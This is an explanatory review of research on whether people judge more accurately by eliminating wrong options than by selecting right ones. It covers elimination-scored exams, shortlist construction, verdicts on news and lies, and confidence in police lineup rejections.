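Students often score higher when they eliminate wrong answers than when they pick the right one. In *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, Bond, Bodger and colleagues (2013) gave life science students at Swansea University 25 questions with five options each. Every student answered each question twice, once by picking an option and once by striking options out. Both versions penalized errors so that random guessing would score zero on average. The 136 first-year students averaged 48.3% with elimination and 44.0% with single answers, and the 40 second-year students averaged 38.0% and 34.6%.

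The marking rules alone could explain the gain. A student who can't decide between two options gets 75% of the marks for that question by keeping both under Coombs's rule, but only 37.5% on average by guessing under negative marking. A student who was stuck like this on three of the 25 questions would score 4.5 percentage points higher with elimination, slightly more than the gain among the first-year students, without judging any option more accurately.

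If the gain came from the generosity of Coombs's rule, it should vanish under Arnold and Arnold's rule. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues compared Arnold and Arnold's rule with negative marking in the real exams of 683 medical students at KU Leuven in Belgium (*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, 2018). First-year master's students took paediatrics by elimination and gynaecology with negative marking, and second-year students did the reverse. After adjusting for students' grades, gender and exam date, the researchers found no significant difference in scores in either course.

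Between 95% and 98% of students taking an elimination exam expressed doubt at least once, and on average they did so on 15% to 19% of the questions. Blank answers were about 5 percentage points less common than under negative marking, and answers that left only one option were about 11 points less common. In gynaecology, women left more blanks than men under negative marking, and elimination greatly reduced that difference.

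Vanderoost and colleagues interpret the change mainly as a reduction in guessing, but they acknowledge that cautious students may have expressed doubt even when they were fairly sure. Otoyo and Bush's trial suggests that this happens. Their 75 computing students answered the questions in three tests both by picking one option and by selecting several if they wished. To encourage effort on both formats, Otoyo and Bush promised to count whichever gave the higher class average.

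A student with no favourite would have averaged the same whether picking one option or selecting several. But in 101 of the 200 pairs of results the student did better by picking one, and in only 52 by selecting several. The differences in the averages were small, at most 0.36 of a mark out of 20. Still, they suggest that students who kept two options often slightly preferred one of them, and that this preference was more often right than wrong. In those cases, picking one option captured knowledge that selecting both did not.

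Results from other trials are mixed. Bond and colleagues report that students in a macroeconomics course studied by Bradbard, Parker and Stone scored 16% higher, in relative terms, on elimination questions than on ordinary ones. But the two formats were marked quite differently, since only the elimination questions carried a penalty.

Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo (1997), in *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*, assigned different people to each of seven testing methods in four subjects. According to Bond and colleagues, the participants were applicants to Israeli universities, and those who eliminated options scored higher than those under negative marking in general knowledge and mathematical reasoning, about the same in figural reasoning, and lower in general reasoning. A general talent for eliminating wrong answers should have raised scores in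 all four subjects.

### Does elimination measure students better?

Examiners care more about reliability, meaning how consistently a test measures differences between students, than about whether marks go up. Lucky guesses make weak students look stronger than they are, so a method that reduces guessing ought to improve reliability.

Bradbard and Green (1986), in *Use of the Coombs Elimination Procedure in Classroom Tests*, used elimination in five tests with 29 statistics students and calculated what the scores would have been under standard procedures. Reliability was modestly higher with elimination than for a standard test. Students guessed less as the course went on, but reliability did not improve between the first and final exams. Vanderoost and colleagues cite two later studies that also found better reliability and two others that found little or no improvement. They also warn that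 elimination takes longer. An examiner who has to drop questions to make time for it could lose whatever reliability it adds.

Ben-Simon and colleagues compared their seven methods on six criteria, and no method was best on all of them. They also found that more able students judged their own knowledge better and so could benefit more from the special methods. This is a drawback in a system meant to give credit for partial knowledge, because the students with the most gaps may be the worst at identifying them.

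More elaborate statistical models can get more information from the same answers. An ordinary test model estimates the chance that a student of a given ability gets a question right. A partial credit model adds intermediate steps, such as narrowing the choice to two options, and estimates how likely a student of each ability is to reach each step. *Modeling partial knowledge on multiple-choice items using elimination testing* (Wu, De Laet and Janssen, 2019) derived such a model for elimination and applied it to an engineering exam. The model can estimate ability more accurately because it uses information about partial knowledge. *Measures of partial knowledge and unexpected responses in multiple-choice tests* (2007), a Taiwanese study of computer-based exams, similarly found fewer unexpected responses when scoring gave partial credit.

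These results are good evidence that partial knowledge exists and that examiners can score it. However, the gain in information comes from letting students report several judgements per question instead of one. Examiners could get much the same information by asking students to rank the options or to give each one a probability.

### The effort of striking out

Newton and colleagues measured the burden on students of giving the extra information. They recruited science undergraduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed answers from 64 of them to 40 general science questions. Each participant answered half the questions by picking the single best answer and the other half by elimination, with the formats swapped between two groups. The researchers told participants how a real exam would score their answers, including a four-mark penalty for eliminating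 the right one, but their marks had no consequences.

On an average question, 70% of participants gained some credit under elimination, compared with 64.6% under single best answer. However, some credit is much easier to earn under elimination, because a single random strike earns it 80% of the time and a random pick only 20%. The 70% figure is below 80% because participants could strike out more than one option. Each further strike earns another mark if it is correct but also adds to the risk of eliminating the right answer. A student who strikes out four options has in effect picked the fifth. The extra five points therefore show that some participants received credit for partial knowledge, but they provide almost no evidence of how accurately participants eliminated options.

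The difference in effort was much larger. On a scale from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high), participants rated their mental effort at an average of 7.34 for elimination and 4.80 for single best answer. Only six of the 64 found elimination less demanding. Most (78%) preferred single best answer, while 8% preferred elimination.

The penalty caused part of the trouble. Newton and colleagues repeated the study with 50 new participants who would simply score zero on a question if they struck out the right answer. The effort rating for elimination fell to 6.68, still well above the 5.14 for single best answer, and 72% preferred single best answer. Unfamiliarity may also have contributed. A survey of 90 students who had taken real elimination exams found a weaker preference for single best answer, 53% to 32%, though only 13% of invited students completed it.

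Students view elimination more favourably when the alternative also carries a penalty. In De Laet and colleagues' survey of 134 engineering students, 78% agreed that they preferred elimination to negative marking. In Bond and colleagues' trial, both year groups preferred elimination straight after the test, but the first-year students preferred single answers by the time they had their exam results. The medical students in Leuven had no statistically significant preference, but they strongly agreed that elimination took longer. Some of the extra time was spent colouring in circles on the answer sheet, because even a student who knew the answer had to mark all four distractors.

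Newton and colleagues suggest that the extra effort comes from the format rather than from harder subject matter, because people mostly found the same questions difficult in both formats. The same pattern would appear if elimination made every question harder by a similar amount. Either way, their participants did not find ruling out wrong answers easier than picking the right one. A student picking an answer can stop after recognising "pancreas", but full marks for elimination require a decision about every option.

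### True and false statements

Striking out a wrong answer sometimes means recognising that a statement is true. One of Newton and colleagues' questions asks which of Io, Ganymede, Europa, Titan and Callisto is not a moon of Jupiter. To strike out Io, a student has to know that it is one. Titan, which orbits Saturn, is the right answer because "Titan is a moon of Jupiter" is false. Four of the 40 questions have this form.

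True–false questions make the distinction clearer because students judge each statement by itself. *Supporting comprehension* describes an experiment in which Couch and colleagues gave students the same four statements either as one multiple-choice question or as four true–false items. Students may be able to answer the multiple-choice question just by recognising the best statement, but the true–false items require them to judge all four.

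Comparing accuracy on true and false statements is still not a clean test of elimination, because a bias towards answering "true" raises accuracy on true statements and lowers it on false ones. In one such comparison, a ten-item quiz on environmental health reported in *Shared Purpose*, an average of 74% of people answered correctly on the five true statements and 51% on the five false ones.

If people were better at eliminating wrong answers, we would expect the opposite result. But this is weak evidence against that idea, because the quiz had so few statements that the averages depend heavily on which ones it included. For example, only 23% of people correctly rejected the claim that unpaved grassy areas are at the highest risk of erosion and flooding, while 81% rejected the claim that breathing is easier on hot days when ozone pollution peaks.

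Questions that ask people to tick every correct option can mislead in the other direction, by making people look better at rejecting wrong options than at recognising right ones. *Knowledge Gaps in Evidence-Based Extravasation Management* reports a survey of surgical specialists in Türkiye about drugs that leak out of a vein into the surrounding tissue. On a question about the features of a Grade 4 leak, no more than 59% ticked any one of the four correct features. On another, about risk factors, over a fifth ticked the wrong option, but most left it unticked. An unticked box may mean only that the person had no opinion about that option.

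### How often students strike out the right answer

The most direct evidence is a record of which options students strike out. De Laet and colleagues published such a record for two first-year engineering exams at KU Leuven, both marked using Arnold and Arnold's rule. In electrical networks, 437 students answered 26 questions, and in philosophy, 454 students answered 30. The answer categories are for questions with four options.

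| Share of questions on which students... | Electrical networks | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| kept only the right answer | 52.5% | 53.9% |
| kept the right answer and one or two distractors | 7.6% | 18.1% |
| struck out nothing | 19.7% | 4.9% |
| struck out the right answer | 20.1% | 23.1% |

Students struck out the right answer on about a quarter of the questions where they struck out anything. But in each exam, about 91% of individual strikes hit a wrong answer, compared with the 75% expected from striking at random.

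Most of those strikes, however, came from students picking one option to keep and striking the other three, so a single decision counted as three eliminations. Suppose a student does this on 100 four-option questions and keeps the right option on 75 of them. Only 25 of the 300 strikes are wrong, so 92% are correct. The Leuven students' results were similar. When they left only one option, it was the right one about 75% of the time in electrical networks and 74% in philosophy, and these answers accounted for more than four-fifths of all strikes.

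The answers that left two or three options are more informative, because those students ruled something out without settling on an answer. About 84% of their strikes were correct in electrical networks and 90% in philosophy. Both figures are above chance, so the students had partial knowledge, but they still sometimes struck out the right answer.

On a small number of questions, students struck out exactly one option. They were right about 86% of the time in electrical networks and 90% in philosophy. Both figures are well below the equal-ability benchmark for a single strike, which is about 98% for people who pick correctly 75% of the time. This doesn't show that the students were worse at eliminating than at picking. They probably struck out only one option on the questions where they knew least, and the benchmark is too high for those questions because it is based on ones they felt able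 to answer. Elimination tests don't allow a fair comparison because they let students decide how many options to strike out. A fair comparison would have one group pick an option and another group strike out exactly one on the same questions.

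## Do people keep the right answer more often when they remove options than when they select them?

People drawing up a shortlist, like students taking an elimination test, can decide how many options to keep. They can select the likely options or remove the unlikely ones. People who remove options end up with longer lists, even though either method could produce the same list. This difference is called the inclusion–exclusion discrepancy.

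In *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment* (1997), the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Yaacov Schul report two studies in which people narrowed down sets of possible answers. Lists made by elimination were significantly longer than lists made by selection, and they contained the right answer more often.

Yaniv and Schul explain this result with two separate thresholds, although it looks like evidence that people are better at eliminating. People want a good reason to think an option is right before they select it, and a good reason to think it is wrong before they remove it. An option that meets neither standard is therefore kept when people remove options but left out when they select them.

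### One set of beliefs, two lists

Suppose someone has to say which of five rivers is the longest in Europe. They select any option they think is at least 35% likely to be right and remove any they think is less than 15% likely.

| River | Chance the person gives it | When selecting | When removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 40% | Kept | Kept |
| Volga | 25% | Left out | Kept |
| Rhine | 20% | Left out | Kept |
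| Loire | 10% | Left out | Removed |
| Thames | 5% | Left out | Removed |

The right answer is the Volga, so only the list made by removal contains it, even though the person believes the same things about the rivers in both cases.

If the person's probabilities are well calibrated, then over many questions like this one, the one-item list will contain the right answer 40% of the time and the three-item list 85% of the time. Correcting for chance doesn't remove the difference. A random list of one river has a 20% chance of containing the right answer and a random list of three has a 60% chance, so the corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.63, and the person still looks more than twice as good at eliminating. The difference disappears only when the lists are equally long. If told to select three rivers, the same person would name the Danube, the Volga and the Rhine, and that list would also contain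 the right answer 85% of the time.

In the extreme case, someone who knows nothing about rivers and removes none of them will always keep the right answer.

*Selection of strategies for narrowing choice options* (Heller, Levin and Goransson, 2002) reports three experiments, including some with questions that had a single correct answer. People who removed options again kept more of them than people who selected options. After correcting for the number of options kept, Heller and colleagues found no difference in decision quality between removing and selecting.

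This is the most direct evidence against a special skill at removing wrong answers, but people could choose their own method, and in one experiment they were more likely to remove options when a question seemed harder. If they removed options mostly on the hard questions, a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed.

About 70% of participants in Heller and colleagues' first experiment chose to make their shortlist by removing options rather than selecting them. Newton and colleagues found that most science students preferred the single best answer format to elimination, but those students were comparing elimination with picking one answer, not with another way of making a shortlist.

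### Why the thresholds differ

In *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice* (2000), Yaniv and Schul propose that people use different thresholds for selecting and removing options because each task implies a different status quo. Options start off the list when people select and on it when they remove, and people need a reason to move an option from its starting position. Doubtful options therefore stay where they started.

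If the two-threshold theory is right, whether people remove or select options should matter most for middling options, since strong options pass both thresholds and weak ones fail both. Yaniv and Schul tested this with realistic career decisions, using options whose strength they had established beforehand. The gap between the two methods was largest for middling options. However, almost any small change in how people judge would affect middling options most, so the result fits the theory without ruling out others.

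*Inclusive and exclusive modes of thinking* (2002), by Yaniv, Schul and colleagues, also describes experiments on Israel's 1999 parliamentary election. Some people predicted which parties would win seats, and others predicted which would not. The second group left more parties in than the first group picked. The gap was again larger for middling parties, and also larger among people who knew less about politics.

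The effect of knowledge fits the two-threshold theory. Someone who has barely heard of a small party has little reason to predict either that it will win a seat or that it will fail, so they leave it off both lists. When the task is to remove options, that party stays in. Switching to removal therefore adds the most options for the least knowledgeable people, but many of those options remain only because people know so little about them.

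People can keep far more options when they remove the ones they don't want than when they select the ones they do. In *The Effect of Inclusion versus Exclusion on Consideration Set Size*, Lee and Park (2019) asked 124 people to imagine planning a family trip to Hawaii and narrow down a list of 12 hotels. People who selected hotels kept 3.4 on average, while people who removed them kept 7.6. Participants chose their own method, and indecisive people were more likely to choose removal, so the two groups were not quite alike. But Lee and Park review earlier studies with the same pattern. In one, people invited more job applicants to interview when they screened by rejecting. In others, customers who removed features from a fully equipped product paid more than customers who added features to a basic one.

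### Choosing and rejecting without a right answer

Studies of preferences, such as choices between hotels, can show whether people judge differently when they remove options than when they select them, but not whether they judge more accurately, because these choices have no right answer.

In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that they do. In one of his eight problems, people decided which of two parents should get sole custody of a child. One parent was average in every respect, and the other had striking strengths and weaknesses. When asked whom to award custody to, 64% named the second parent, but so did 55% of another group asked whom to deny it to. The two figures would add up to 100% if both questions led to the same decisions. Shafir argued that people look for good points when they choose and bad points when they reject.

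Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight problems with 1,026 people. The two custody figures were 54% and 48%. Two problems gave results like Shafir's, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect, so the average effect was about zero.

In Chandrashekar and colleagues' data, however, a clear favourite got less support when people were rejecting options than when they were choosing. 91% chose one election candidate over another, but only 71% kept that candidate when asked whom to reject. In two lottery problems, support for the favourite fell from 85% to 67% and from 82% to 69%. The researchers found support for the theory that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, and so give more weight to the differences between options when choosing.

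Some people may also have misread the question. If a quarter of those asked to reject an option had named their favourite by mistake, support would have fallen to 70%, 68% and 66% in the three problems, close to the actual figures. Neither explanation suggests that people tell options apart better when rejecting.

*Choosing what I want or keeping what I should* (2011) reports four studies in which people's shortlists matched their own priorities better when they removed options than when they selected them. The difference was larger for people who knew less about the subject. One suggested reason is that selecting makes people think about each option's good points, so they come to like options they had first rated lower. Another is that people who select tend to include luxuries they would like, while people who remove tend to keep what they think they ought to choose. But a list can match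 someone's priorities without containing the right answer, so these results don't contradict those of Heller and colleagues.

### "Best" picks and "worst" picks

In best–worst scaling, a survey method, people see several options and name the best and the worst. Unlike on exam questions, a random guesser is as likely to be right about the worst option as about the best. With three options and no ties in preference, the chance is one in three for each.

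One experiment used this method to study support programmes for people with chronic pain. Researchers randomly assigned 156 people to name the programme they liked most in each of 12 sets of three, and 155 others to name the one they liked least. The "worst" picks were less consistent, with random variation about 20% larger. The two groups also seemed to have different priorities. Their picks implied that people naming the best programme would pay about £16 for personalised information, compared with about £8.50 for people naming the worst. The estimate of random variation assumes that both groups have the same priorities, so some of the apparent inconsistency may instead reflect a difference in what people focused on.

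Other evidence is mixed. In *Testing the stability of utility parameters*, Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017) found that estimates of what people valued differed between "best" and "worst" picks in all three survey datasets they analysed. In one survey, though, people ranked options both by repeatedly naming the best and by alternating between best and worst, and the two rankings agreed closely. Giergiczny and colleagues attribute the differences in estimated willingness to pay between those two methods to the statistical model, not to people's behaviour. They also cite a study by Hawkins and colleagues in which a single preference scale explained both best and worst picks.

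According to *Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?*, 114 of 119 studies that used the method in agricultural and environmental economics assumed, without checking, that best and worst choices were consistent. The paper's own case study suggests that the inconsistency may occur only in some respondents.

### Removing options one at a time

Removal might also help by making people look at more of the options. Suppose someone faces eleven options but can only attend to a few at once. If they choose directly, they may pick the best of the three they noticed and miss a better one. In sequential elimination, they instead compare at least two options at a time and discard one that is worse than another, until one is left. That one must be the best of the eleven, because they never discard the best option.

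The argument assumes that every comparison is correct. If each comparison has a 5% chance of discarding the best option, that option will survive ten comparisons only about 60% of the time.

*Economic Rationality under Cognitive Limitations* (Guan, 2025) is a registered plan for a randomised trial of sequential elimination. In it, 600 people would make 24 choices, each among eleven lotteries. One group would eliminate lotteries one by one, and another would examine them all and then choose directly. Because elimination might help only by slowing people down, a third group would choose directly but spend at least 35 seconds on each problem, about as long as elimination took in a pilot.

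Guan's main hypothesis is that people with lower cognitive ability make more consistent choices, meaning choices that don't contradict one another, when they eliminate options. The trial is large enough to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 41% to about 61% in the share of these people whose choices are fully consistent, but it could easily miss a smaller rise. The registry entry lists no results, and neither does the entry for an earlier experiment with 253 people, which Guan (2020) registered as *Decision-making Procedures, Rational Choice and Welfare* and completed in June 2020.

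Even a positive result would not show that elimination leads to better answers, because people can choose consistently without choosing well. Someone who always takes the safest lottery, for example, is perfectly consistent whether or not that is a good rule. Caliari (2026), in *On the relation between rationality and consistency*, found that less sophisticated decision-makers often follow simple rules and so behave consistently, while more sophisticated ones sometimes randomise on purpose and appear inconsistent.

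### Choosing from a longer list

A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but someone may still have to choose from it. The person in the river example would pick the Danube from either list and be right 40% of the time on questions like that one. Someone who knew nothing about rivers and picked at random from that person's three-river list would be right only 28% of the time.

Levin, Jasper and Forbes (1998), in *Choosing versus rejecting options at different stages of decision making*, followed people to a final choice. In one experiment people narrowed down 24 cars in three stages, and in another they narrowed down 32 graduate schools. Those who excluded options kept more of them in the first two stages than those who selected options, apparently because they held on to the ones they were unsure about. But the two groups' final choices did not differ systematically. These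 tasks had no right answer, but the results suggest that keeping extra options is of little use if people then judge them much as they did before.

The longer list becomes useful when someone with new information chooses from it. Suppose a second person reviews the three rivers and, when the right answer is among them, picks it with probability r. The final answer is then right with probability 0.85r, which is higher than the 40% from accepting the Danube if r is above 47%. A blind guess among the three would make r 33%, so the reviewer has to know something about rivers, but not much.

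If the reviewer can check each river conclusively, say by looking up its length, the three-river list leads to the right answer 85% of the time. Checking all five would raise that to 100%, so the shortlist is worth using only when checks take enough time or effort to justify losing the right answer 15% of the time. The reviewer could get the same three rivers by asking the first person to select the three most likely.

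## Is a "no" more trustworthy than a "yes"?

When people choose from a shortlist of answers to a question such as which river is the longest in Europe, only one option can be right. But people often judge things one at a time. Someone reading a series of headlines, for example, could believe all of them or none. A general tendency to believe or to doubt can then affect the results as much as skill at telling true from false. This may be why research on false news and research on lying seem to disagree about whether people are better at recognising truth or falsehood.

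### True and false headlines

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news items. Most of the false items came from fact-checking websites. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 results, and the average gap was 1.12 standard deviations, which is large.

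Pfänder and Altay also compared people's ratings with those of a perfect judge, who would give every true item the top rating and every false item the bottom one. On average, ratings of true news fell short of the top by 0.32 standard deviations more than ratings of false news rose above the bottom. People were therefore somewhat better at rating false news as false than true news as true, which seems to support the popular belief about elimination.

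However, the size of this difference depended heavily on the study's design. It was about 0.51 standard deviations when people rated headlines on a four-point scale, 0.22 when they chose between two answers, and almost zero on a seven-point scale. It was also larger when headlines came with a picture and an opening line, as they do on social media, than when they appeared alone. If people were really better at recognising falsehood, the difference should not appear or disappear depending on the number of points on the rating scale.

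Politics mattered even more. When news went against people's own politics, they doubted true items more than they believed false ones, by 0.58 standard deviations. When it suited their politics, they leaned towards believing too much, by 0.20 standard deviations, but that difference could be due to chance. People distinguished true from false news about equally well in both cases, so they seem to have applied a stricter standard to news they disliked.

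The choice of headlines may also explain some of the result. Fact-checkers may tend to investigate stories that already look suspicious, which would be easy to reject. In three of the papers, researchers instead collected headlines as news outlets published them, and participants and professional fact-checkers or researchers judged them soon afterwards. The 10,170 participants were worse than average at telling true news from false, and they believed false news more than they doubted true news.

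In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. They used individual answers rather than averages to estimate sensitivity and response bias separately. People correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones, and had no overall bias towards either answer. Some experiments showed a bias towards "true" and others towards "false", which Sultan and colleagues suggest may reflect the headlines researchers chose.

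Older people and people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they were also more inclined to say "false". Both tendencies raised their accuracy on false headlines, but on true headlines the inclination to say "false" worked against their better ability to tell the difference. People were much more likely to call familiar headlines true, whether or not they were, but they were not clearly better or worse at telling true from false.

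Training can have a similar effect. Sultan and colleagues describe work by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that people seemed better at spotting misinformation after an intervention only because they had become more likely to call news false. Police made the same kind of mistake when they adopted one-at-a-time lineups, which made witnesses more cautious but not more accurate.

### Truths and lies

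Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who judged whether strangers were lying. The typical message lasted 52 seconds, and in most studies half the messages were lies. People were right 54% of the time overall, but they correctly classified 61% of truths and only 47% of lies. *Deception Detection Accuracy* explains that this difference, called the veracity effect, arises because people guess "honest" more often than "lying".

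The average d′ in these studies was 0.24. A person with that sensitivity and no bias would correctly judge about 55% of both truths and lies. The gap between 61% and 47% therefore reflects people's readiness to believe others, not a special skill at recognising honesty. Bond and DePaulo also found that groups who caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). The groups therefore differed mainly in how suspicious they were, since more skilled groups should have done better on both lies and truths.

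It makes sense that people lean towards believing a speaker and doubting some kinds of news. Most of what people hear in conversation is true, and Bond and DePaulo think people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because that accuses the speaker of being a liar. These reasons for belief don't apply to a headline on a social media site, and trust in news is low in much of the world.

A speaker's situation can change how often judges believe them without making lies easier to detect. Judges called about 53% of statements true in studies where speakers had a special reason to want to be believed, compared with 57% where they had none. The overall share of correct judgements was nearly the same. Bond and DePaulo suggest that anxious speakers look like the popular stereotype of a liar whether or not they are lying. However, in experiments that varied motivation directly, lies were slightly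 easier to detect when speakers were motivated.

### The rarer verdict is right more often

When people judge equal numbers of true and false items and are better at recognising the false ones, their "false" verdicts are less trustworthy than their "true" verdicts. Pfänder and Altay illustrate their measure with two imaginary studies. In study A, people accept 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, and in study B they accept 80% and 50%. The table shows how often their verdicts would be right, next to Bond and DePaulo's results for lies.

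| | Study A | Study B | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true items | 50% | 80% | 61% |
| Accuracy on false items | 80% | 50% | 47% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| "True" verdicts that are right | 71% | 62% | 54% |
| "False" verdicts that are right | 62% | 71% | 56% |

People in studies A and B are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. In study A, they recognise 80% of the false headlines but also reject half of the true ones, so only 62% of their "false" verdicts are right. In study B, people recognise only half of the false headlines, but 71% of their "false" verdicts are right.

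To see why, let H be the share of true items that people accept and F the share of false items that they accept. If true and false items are equally common, then:

share of "true" verdicts that are right = 1/2 + (H − F) / (2(H + F))

share of "false" verdicts that are right = 1/2 + (H − F) / (2(2 − H − F))

The two formulas differ only in their denominators, which are proportional to how often people give each verdict. As long as people do better than chance, the verdict they give less often is more likely to be right. People who rarely say "false" say it only when an item seems especially suspicious, so those verdicts are more likely to be right.

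Bond and DePaulo's judges fit this rule. They called about 57% of messages truthful. They were worse at catching lies than at recognising truths, but when half the messages were lies, 55.8% of their "lie" verdicts were right, compared with 54.1% of their "truth" verdicts. If people lean towards doubting news, as Pfänder and Altay found on average, the rule implies that their "true" verdicts are slightly more trustworthy than their "false" ones.

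All of this assumes equal numbers of true and false items, which is common in experiments but not in life. When most items are true, as in news, even the verdict people give less often can be wrong most of the time. If nine headlines in ten were true, people like those in study B would still say "false" less often than "true", but only 22% of their "false" verdicts would be right.

### When a witness rejects everyone

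These percentages average together confident and hesitant verdicts. A person's noes may be useful even if they are often wrong, as long as the person can say which ones are reliable. Research on police lineups has looked closely at whether witnesses can do this.

In a typical American photo lineup, a witness sees the suspect among five "fillers", people who fit the culprit's description but whom the police know to be innocent. The witness can pick one person or reject the whole lineup. Researchers have concentrated on picks because mistaken identification is probably the leading cause of wrongful convictions, as Seale-Carlisle (2024) notes in *Improving the diagnostic value of lineup rejections*. But witnesses reject about 35% of lineups, according to Iowa State (2023).

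Yilmaz, Lebensfeld and Wilson (2022), in *The Reveal Procedure*, showed people a 30-second video of a man painting graffiti on a classroom wall, then a lineup that did or didn't include him. In the largest of their three experiments, people who saw an ordinary lineup identified the guilty man 75% of the time. When he was absent, 27% picked one of the six faces, so about 4.5% would have picked any particular innocent suspect. People were therefore about 17 times as likely to identify the suspect when he was guilty as when he was innocent. They rejected 73% of lineups without the culprit and 19% of lineups with him, so they were only about four times as likely to reject a lineup when the suspect was innocent as when he was guilty.

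The fillers explain much of this difference. A witness who picks the wrong person usually picks a filler, so the police know at once that the choice is wrong. They have no similar way to detect a mistaken rejection.

The contrast is greater when witnesses are cautious. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* reports an experiment with eight-person lineups in which 222 of 293 people rejected the lineup. They rejected 91% of lineups without the culprit, but also 59% of those with him, so a rejection was only weak evidence of innocence. People who picked somebody were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for those who rejected the lineup. This again fits the rule that the rarer verdict is more often right.

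When witnesses identify somebody, their confidence is usually a good guide to whether they are right. But earlier research often found that when witnesses rejected a lineup, their confidence was little help in judging whether they were right. In some of the conditions that Brewer and Wells tested in 2006, highly confident rejections were no more accurate than hesitant ones.

### Why "none of them" says so little

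Rejecting a lineup means judging that none of the faces is the culprit's, so a witness can be sure that the suspect is innocent without being sure that the rejection is correct. For example, if a witness thinks that each of six faces has a 5% chance of being the culprit's, they should be 95% sure that the suspect is innocent, but only 70% sure that the culprit isn't in the lineup.

The opposite problem is also possible. A witness might reject the lineup with high confidence because the other five faces look nothing like the culprit, even though the suspect looks a little familiar. In both cases, the police can't tell from the confidence rating how well the suspect matches the witness's memory.

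Signal detection theory shows how much information this can lose. In the model that Yilmaz and colleagues use, each face feels familiar to some degree. Familiarity averages 0 for innocent faces and a higher value, say 1.5, for the culprit's face, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The witness identifies the most familiar face if its familiarity exceeds a cut-off, and otherwise rejects the lineup. Witnesses who make an identification base their confidence on the familiarity of the face they picked, but those who reject the lineup may base theirs on the average familiarity of all the faces.

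If so, the culprit's face gets lost in the average. Replacing one of six innocent faces with the culprit's raises the average by only 1.5/6 = 0.25. An average of six feelings also varies less than a single one, with a standard deviation of 1/√6, or about 0.41. The separation between lineups with and without the culprit is therefore 0.25/0.41, or about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the culprit's face alone. In general, averaging over n faces divides the separation by √n. (The exact figures for rejected lineups differ, because witnesses reject only lineups in which no face seems familiar enough.)

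Yilmaz and colleagues ran this model on 100,000 simulated lineups, half of which contained the culprit. High-confidence rejections were correct 76% of the time when confidence depended on the average face, and 89% when it depended on the suspect's face. Simulated witnesses also rejected more innocent suspects with high confidence, 22% instead of 11%, while the share of guilty suspects they rejected with high confidence stayed at 3%. These figures come from one choice of settings, but the model predicted the same pattern in every case the researchers tried where confidence was more informative for identifications than for rejections.

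Nobody knows for certain that real witnesses use the average. Yilmaz and colleagues point out that witnesses might use the sum, or only the two most familiar faces. In each case, the practical remedy is to ask about the suspect directly.

### Asking about one face at a time

*The Rule Out Procedure* (Smith, Ayala and Ying, 2023) tested such a remedy with 3,281 people. Witnesses first pick somebody or reject the lineup, as usual. They then say how confident they are that each face they didn't pick is not the culprit's. When a witness picks a filler in an ordinary lineup, the police get no direct information about the suspect. With the new procedure, the same witness might say of the suspect, "I'm 100% sure it isn't number four."

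In the experiment, people watched a 90-second video of a simulated crime, then unscrambled words for four or five minutes before seeing the photographs. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy when they rejected a whole lineup, but much more strongly when they rejected individual faces. Rejecting faces individually also distinguished guilty from innocent suspects better than an ordinary lineup did.

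It even did better than a "showup", in which the witness sees only a photograph of the suspect. The showup did better than the ordinary lineup, as signal detection theory had predicted, because every answer in a showup is about the suspect. Smith and colleagues conclude that earlier lineups failed to detect innocence because of their design, not the limits of people's memory for faces.

When the culprit was absent, 11% of people who saw an ordinary lineup rejected it with complete confidence, while 43% of those who used the new procedure were completely confident that the innocent suspect was not the culprit. The accuracy of completely confident rejections rose from 81% to 87%, according to Iowa State, where Smith and Ayala worked.

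These figures slightly overstate the procedure's benefit. Some of the increase probably comes from witnesses who picked a filler and then ruled out the suspect, because an ordinary lineup doesn't ask those witnesses about the suspect. The procedure may also clear more guilty people. If guilty and innocent suspects were equally common, accuracies of 81% and 87% would mean that witnesses ruled out about 6% of guilty suspects with complete confidence, up from about 3%. Each confident rejection is more likely to be correct, but there are so many more of them that the number of mistakes also rises.

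When people rejected the lineup in the reveal procedure, Yilmaz and colleagues showed them which face was the suspect's and asked only how confident they were that he wasn't the man in the video. People couldn't change their decision, so any difference between the two procedures had to come from the confidence ratings.

| Experiment | People analysed | Accuracy of high-confidence rejections, ordinary lineup | Accuracy with the suspect revealed |
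|---|---|---|---|
| Six faces | 1,028 | 83% | 94% |
| Six faces, repeated | 1,380 | 83% | 93% |
| Nine faces | 938 | 87% | 89% |

("High confidence" means a rating of at least 90%.)

The improvement with nine faces was small enough to be due to chance. This is somewhat surprising, because the averaging theory predicts that ordinary rejections are less informative in larger lineups, which leaves more room for improvement. However, in all three experiments, innocent suspects received significantly more high-confidence rejections when the experimenters revealed who the suspect was, while guilty suspects did not. Confidence in ordinary rejections was also more useful in these experiments than in some earlier ones, so the advantage of asking about one face may be greater elsewhere.

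Real police would have to be careful about pointing out the suspect, because the best practice is that the officer running a lineup doesn't know who the suspect is and so can't influence the witness. A computer could reveal the suspect to the witness without telling the officer, or the witness could rate every face, as in the rule-out procedure.

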